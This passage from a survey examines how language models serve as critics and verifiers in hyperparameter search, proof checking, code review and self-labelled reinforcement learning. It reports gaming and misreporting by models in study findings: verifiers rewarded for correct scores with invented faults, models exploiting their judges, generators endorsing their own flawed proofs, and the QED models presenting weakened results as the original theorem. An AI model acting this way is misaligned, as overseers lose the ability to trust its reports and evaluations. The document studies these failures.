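The closest comparable test with newer models is *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues, 2026). Language models suggested settings for predictive models on eight datasets, starting each search from the same default. With Claude Haiku, the main adviser, accuracy was 0.2 percentage points higher than with random search from the same default after two evaluations, but 0.37 points lower after 12.

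Nearly all of the differences on separate test data came from one dataset, Vehicle. Random search reached 82.4% on it with 40 evaluations, while five of seven advisers, including GPT-5-chat, stayed between 73% and 75% with 12. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max, reached 82.0%. More evaluations probably wouldn't have helped the five that failed, since Claude Haiku made no progress between its 12th and 40th. Those five kept suggesting reasonable settings close to the default, so even reasonable suggestions can produce a directional error if none of them is very different from the default.

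Rodrigues and colleagues also replaced 40% of suggestions with invalid ones on three datasets. Final accuracy was 88.9% or 89.0% with or without a filter to catch the invalid suggestions, because a search that keeps its best result discards the failures.

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, found a similar lack of exploration. They gave each method 24 hours to tune the training of a small language model, and measured how many bits the trained model needed per byte of text, where lower is better. Random search lowered this from a starting value of 0.991 to 0.987. Qwen3.5-27B, choosing from the same settings, lowered it only to 0.990, and its choices varied about an eighth as much as the random ones.

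The same model was useful when it had less control. In a hybrid method, a conventional optimiser made most of the choices and showed the language model its current estimates. With the language model making 30% of the choices, the method scored 0.976, compared with 0.979 for the conventional optimiser alone (lower is better). Raising the share to 80% gave a score of 0.990, worse than random search. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.974 at the 30% share, but Ferreira and colleagues tried the 80% share only with the smaller Qwen models, in just two runs each.

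Advice can also improve a search. When Zhao and colleagues removed the judge's written comments from MADE, the evolutionary system with a model judge, and passed on only its scores, the chart score fell from 59.85 to 54.30. The same judge gave the final scores, so the comments may have helped partly by showing the writer what that judge scores highly.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) is less favourable to elaborate guidance. It compares systems that evolve programs with two simple methods, one that samples programs independently and one that shows the model some earlier programs that ran. In every setting, at least one simple method matched or beat the evolutionary system on the same budget. However, taking the better of the two in each setting gives the simple methods an advantage.

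The strongest current models give much better advice than the 8B critic. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models direct AI research only in words, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but on the other seven it was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human expert on each task. GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient as the experts. Separating the adviser from the coder did no measurable harm, as Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 as an adviser and 0.80 when it did both jobs.

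Jaffe and Sherburn didn't include a search that chose its experiments at random, so their results don't rule out tasks on which a strong adviser is worse than no adviser. They found that the models were worse than the experts at telling real improvements from noise. In the best human runs, the experts first measured how much results varied between repeats, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

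## Checking the critic's claims

If a search discards a critic's advice only after it leads to a poor step, the search has already used an evaluation on that advice. Developers can also check a critique before using it, because its claims are true or false. For example, if a critic objects that a proof's fourth step divides by zero and it doesn't, the objection is wrong however many critics repeat it. A check can therefore remove a systematic error that voting among critics would not, provided the checker doesn't make the same error.

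### Rewarding a verifier for real faults

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write and assess mathematical proofs in ordinary language. They began with a verifier that reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, and lists the faults it finds. It then gives the proof a score *s*′, which is 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs on the same scale, and reinforcement learning rewarded the verifier for matching their score *s*:

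reward = *R*_format × *R*_score, where *R*_score = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

*R*_format is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 if it doesn't.

This reward does not depend on the list of faults. Suppose the mathematicians gave a proof 0 because its induction step fails. A verifier that gives it 0 because of a nonexistent error in the first line still earns the full reward. Some of Mahmud's hardware reviewers also reached the right verdict for an invented reason, but training with this reward would reinforce such errors.

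Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses. It judges whether the named faults exist and whether they justify the score. Its rating became a third factor in the reward:

reward = *R*_format × *R*_score × *R*_meta

Because the factors multiply, a right score no longer makes up for an invented fault. On validation proofs, the meta-verifier's average quality rating for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. Testing only the scores would not have revealed the improvement. However, the meta-verifier also supplied the rewards, and a model can learn to exploit the judge it trains against. Expert ratings of the new analyses would be stronger evidence.

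### Labelling a proof by its worst confirmed fault

As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to find, and labelling them by hand took longer. Shao and colleagues automated the work with this rule:

1. The verifier writes *n* independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports faults *m* times. The analysis is valid if most of these assessments confirm its findings.
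3. If at least *k* of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score.
4. If no analysis reports a fault that the meta-verifier confirms, the proof receives a 1.
5. The developers discard any other proof or send it to experts.

This rule replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure.

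The rule differs from a vote because a few analyses can overrule all the others if their objection holds up. Suppose each analysis has a 20% chance of finding a subtle fault in a flawed proof and a 10% chance of inventing one in a correct proof. With 16 independent analyses, the way of combining them makes a large difference:

| The proof fails if | Flawed proofs caught | Correct proofs rejected |
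|---|---|---|
| Most analyses report a fault | under 1% | under 1% |
| Any analysis reports a fault | 97% | 81% |
| Any analysis reports a fault that a check confirms | 97% | 8% |

The last row assumes *k* = 1 and a check that is right 95% of the time. Running the verifier repeatedly gives it more chances to find the fault, and the check keeps the extra false alarms from counting. The meta-verifier's errors still have to average out over the *m* assessments, but confirming a named fault is easier than finding one.

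### Sixty-four proofs and sixty-four analyses

For the hardest competition problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 runs a population search. It starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 analyses of each. In each round, it selects the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that report faults. The model writes a revised proof from each pair, which makes 512 new proofs per round. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 of its checks or after 16 rounds.

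One model, the final proof generator, did all the writing and all the judging. This is risky, because models tend to accept their own mistakes. Shao and colleagues had seen this themselves. When they asked a generator to prove a statement and assess the proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the generator for honest assessments as well as good proofs:

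reward = *R*_format × (0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × *R*_score × *R*_meta)

A worthless proof that the model presents as complete earns nothing. The same proof with an accurate account of its faults earns 0.24.

The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the top human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's evaluation of its own proofs.

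The results show that the whole system works, but they don't show how much of its success comes from checking and how much from the search's selection rule. Shao and colleagues didn't run the search with a verifier trained without *R*_meta, or with a different selection rule. The checking took place in training. The search itself uses averaging to select proofs and unanimity to decide when to stop. It doesn't send individual analyses to the meta-verifier, so an invented fault can reach the reviser unchecked.

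The stopping rule suggests that the training mattered. If the verifier wrongly rejected a correct proof 5% of the time, and its errors were independent, the proof would pass all 64 checks only 4% of the time. At a 1% error rate, it would pass 53% of the time. So the search can stop early only if there are some correct proofs that the verifier almost never rejects.

### Stricter panels in 2026

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a similar search from three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra: the standard model, one trained to imitate good proofs and analyses, and one trained by reinforcement learning. They dropped the reward for honest self-assessment. Their system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold threshold.

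The search accepts a proof only if the imitation-trained and reinforcement-trained versions each give it full marks eight times. Moshkov and colleagues tested this rule against others on 300 mostly difficult proofs. They counted a proof as correct if a jury of three models from other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) gave it full marks.

| Judges | Full marks needed | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
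|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Imitation-trained | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both trained versions | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The unanimous rule has the lowest *J* in the table, 0.18, but it suits a search. A false acceptance ends the search with a wrong proof, while a false rejection only delays the result, because the proof stays in the pool and the search can revise it or submit it later. Under the unanimous rule, a correct proof is 17 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. When 12 votes are enough, it is less than three times as likely.

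Requiring a unanimous vote still doesn't catch an error that every judge makes. The search accepted 25 proofs, and the jury gave 23 of them full marks. It gave one of the other two zero, because the proof relied on a false claim of symmetry and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. All three Nemotron versions had given this proof full marks eight times out of eight, so no rule for combining those 24 votes could have rejected it.

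The jury also overlooked flaws. When the contest ended, the system and the jury each estimated the total at about 32 points, two more than the official graders awarded. Both had given too much credit to the proofs for Problems 3 and 6.

Comparing a critic's explanation with an expert's account of a proof's faults can make the check more reliable. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had mathematicians mark the faults in university-level proofs written by models, then used 888 of these proofs to test other models as verifiers. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% with an explanation that matched the experts' account. So about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete reason. Across all the models, the average share of invalid proofs caught fell by 12.3 percentage points when a matching explanation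 was required.

Kong and colleagues also trained a verifier with a reward for finding the same faults as the experts. Their meta-verifier can see the expert's notes, which makes its task much easier than the one DeepSeek's meta-verifier has. It agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the same kind of reward to judging images. Its training worked better when the verifier marked a fault with a box on the image than when it described the fault in words.

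An open problem has no known solution to compare with. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes three runs of a multi-agent search on one such problem. With a single verifier, the search would have announced a solution three times, but a second, independent model blocked it each time. No expert ruled on the three disputed proofs, and a second check by the first model might have blocked them too. A quarter of the results the search stored for later use came from refutations. A valid objection to one proof can become a false lemma when an agent reads it without the argument it was meant to refute.

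### Running the code under review

For computer code, a developer can test an objection by running the program. Jin and Chen built a filter for reviewers that reject a program and propose a repair. The filter runs both versions on the available tests and on extra inputs written by a model, and then applies these rules:

- If both versions pass and behave alike, the repair was unnecessary, so the filter reverses the rejection.
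- If the original passes and the repair fails, the filter also reverses it.
- If the original fails and the repair passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter falls back on the original tests and asks the reviewer again, up to twice. The rejection stands if this settles nothing.

Jin and Chen report that the filter lowered the average false-rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and by more than half on the other two collections. False acceptances rose slightly for most models because some buggy programs pass weak tests.

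When Farrag tried the filter with newer reviewers, it reversed only 62 of 195 rejections of Python programs labelled correct.

| What the filter found | Rejections | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions gave the same outputs | 39 | Reversed |
| The repair failed where the original did not | 23 | Reversed |
| The two versions gave different outputs | 82 | Upheld |
| The original crashed or hung on an input that the repair could handle | 35 | Upheld |
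| Inconclusive | 16 | Upheld |

The false-rejection rate fell from 12.5% to 8.6%, while false acceptance rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. The 8.6% overstates the filter's errors, because many of the rejections it upheld were justified. Farrag examined the 82 cases with different outputs and found that the written requirement supported the repair in 57 and the supposedly correct program in only two. The filter reversed 30 of the 58 rejections of programs with no known defect. It could still uphold a false rejection if the repair changed the program's behaviour on an input for which the requirement specifies no answer.

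Showing reviewers some test results helped much less. Farrag ran the examples printed in each requirement and added the results to the prompt. False rejection fell by 1.5 percentage points with the original audited labels. After the disputed labels were settled, the drop was 0.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Passing the examples seldom changed a verdict, perhaps because objections often concern inputs that the examples don't cover.

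Being able to run code didn't guarantee a relevant test either. Farrag let OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, execute code while it reviewed 300 programs. The agent used commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of these it replaced the program with its own repair and ran only the repair. These runs tested whether the repair worked, but not whether the original program had the alleged fault. The agent rejected every buggy program, but also 18.2% of the correct ones.

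### A few outside checks during training

Without an answer key, developers can train a model by treating its own most common answer to each question as correct. When that answer is wrong, training makes it even more common. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the most common answer is wrong much more often on harder problems. In one run that Gupta and Joshi report, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the training reward kept rising.

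*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds one outside check per question. The model writes eight answers, and the most common one becomes the candidate. Software translates the question and candidate into the formal language Lean and searches for a proof. If it finds one, the answers that match the candidate earn a reward. Otherwise, the candidate receives a small penalty, and the remaining answers earn rewards according to how well they agree with one another.

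| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| JURY-RL | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Majority answer | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Lean check, with the majority rewarded even if it fails | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |

These are averages over nine tests. JURY-RL matched training on true answers, even though 15.5% of the answers its Lean pipeline accepted were wrong, mainly because of translation errors.

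The last two rows of the table cast doubt on Chen and colleagues' conclusion that rewarding an unverified majority does harm. If the majority earns the reward whether or not the check succeeds, the check has no effect, and the two rows describe the same reward. Yet their scores differ by 4.4 and 7.3 points on the Qwen models, more than JURY-RL's advantage over majority voting. Some other difference between the runs must be responsible, perhaps when each one collapsed, so the size of JURY-RL's advantage is uncertain.

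Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, instead obtain true answers for 20% of the questions and choose those questions carefully. They measure how far a majority label misleads training by the distance between two lists of GRPO advantages:

gap = ‖advantages under the true answer − advantages under the majority answer‖

The gap is zero when the majority is right. It is largest when the majority is wrong but a large minority of answers are right, because the model could have learned from those right answers. Computing the gap requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues train small classifiers to predict the gap. Their method keeps the majority labels that look most reliable, obtains true answers for the questions with the largest predicted gap, and drops the remaining questions.

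| Labels used in training | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True answers for a random 20%, majority answers for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| True answers for a chosen 20%, doubtful questions dropped | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True answers for all questions | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

The scores are averages over six mathematics tests. The chosen labels closed 55% to 88% of the gap in scores between training on majority answers and training on a full answer key, while randomly chosen labels made almost no difference. Part of the benefit came from dropping doubtful questions. Training on the randomly chosen 20% alone worked better than adding majority answers for the rest, so correcting a fifth of the labels helped little while the other wrong labels stayed in the training data.

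Even an unreliable check can help choose an answer if it isn't the only factor. Gupta and Joshi report a method that gives more weight to answers that a software tool confirms, although only 25–39% of the tool's confirmations were right. The method beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test. Discarding every answer that the tool didn't confirm made results worse.

### Checks against the wrong standard

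A check can be accurate and still apply the wrong standard. Under DeepSeek's rubric, a proof that cites a published result without proving it can't get full marks. If a verifier objects to such a citation, the meta-verifier should confirm the objection, even if a human grader would allow it. Tests have the same weakness, as when model-written tests rejected correct software repairs.

The medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a strong judge also got worse overall because its rubric left out qualities such as brevity. Improving the rubric requires better information about what a good answer contains. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, models trained on rubrics written with access to a reference answer scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical responses, while models trained on rubrics written without one scored 32.0.

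A model can also prove a different statement from the one it was given. *QED* (2026) describes a system that writes proofs for open problems. Its models sometimes strengthened an assumption or proved only a special case, then presented the result as the original theorem. Every step of such a proof can be valid, so a checker has to compare the statement with the original problem as well as follow the argument. When a single verifier had to check the statement, the citations and every step, it repeatedly missed critical errors.
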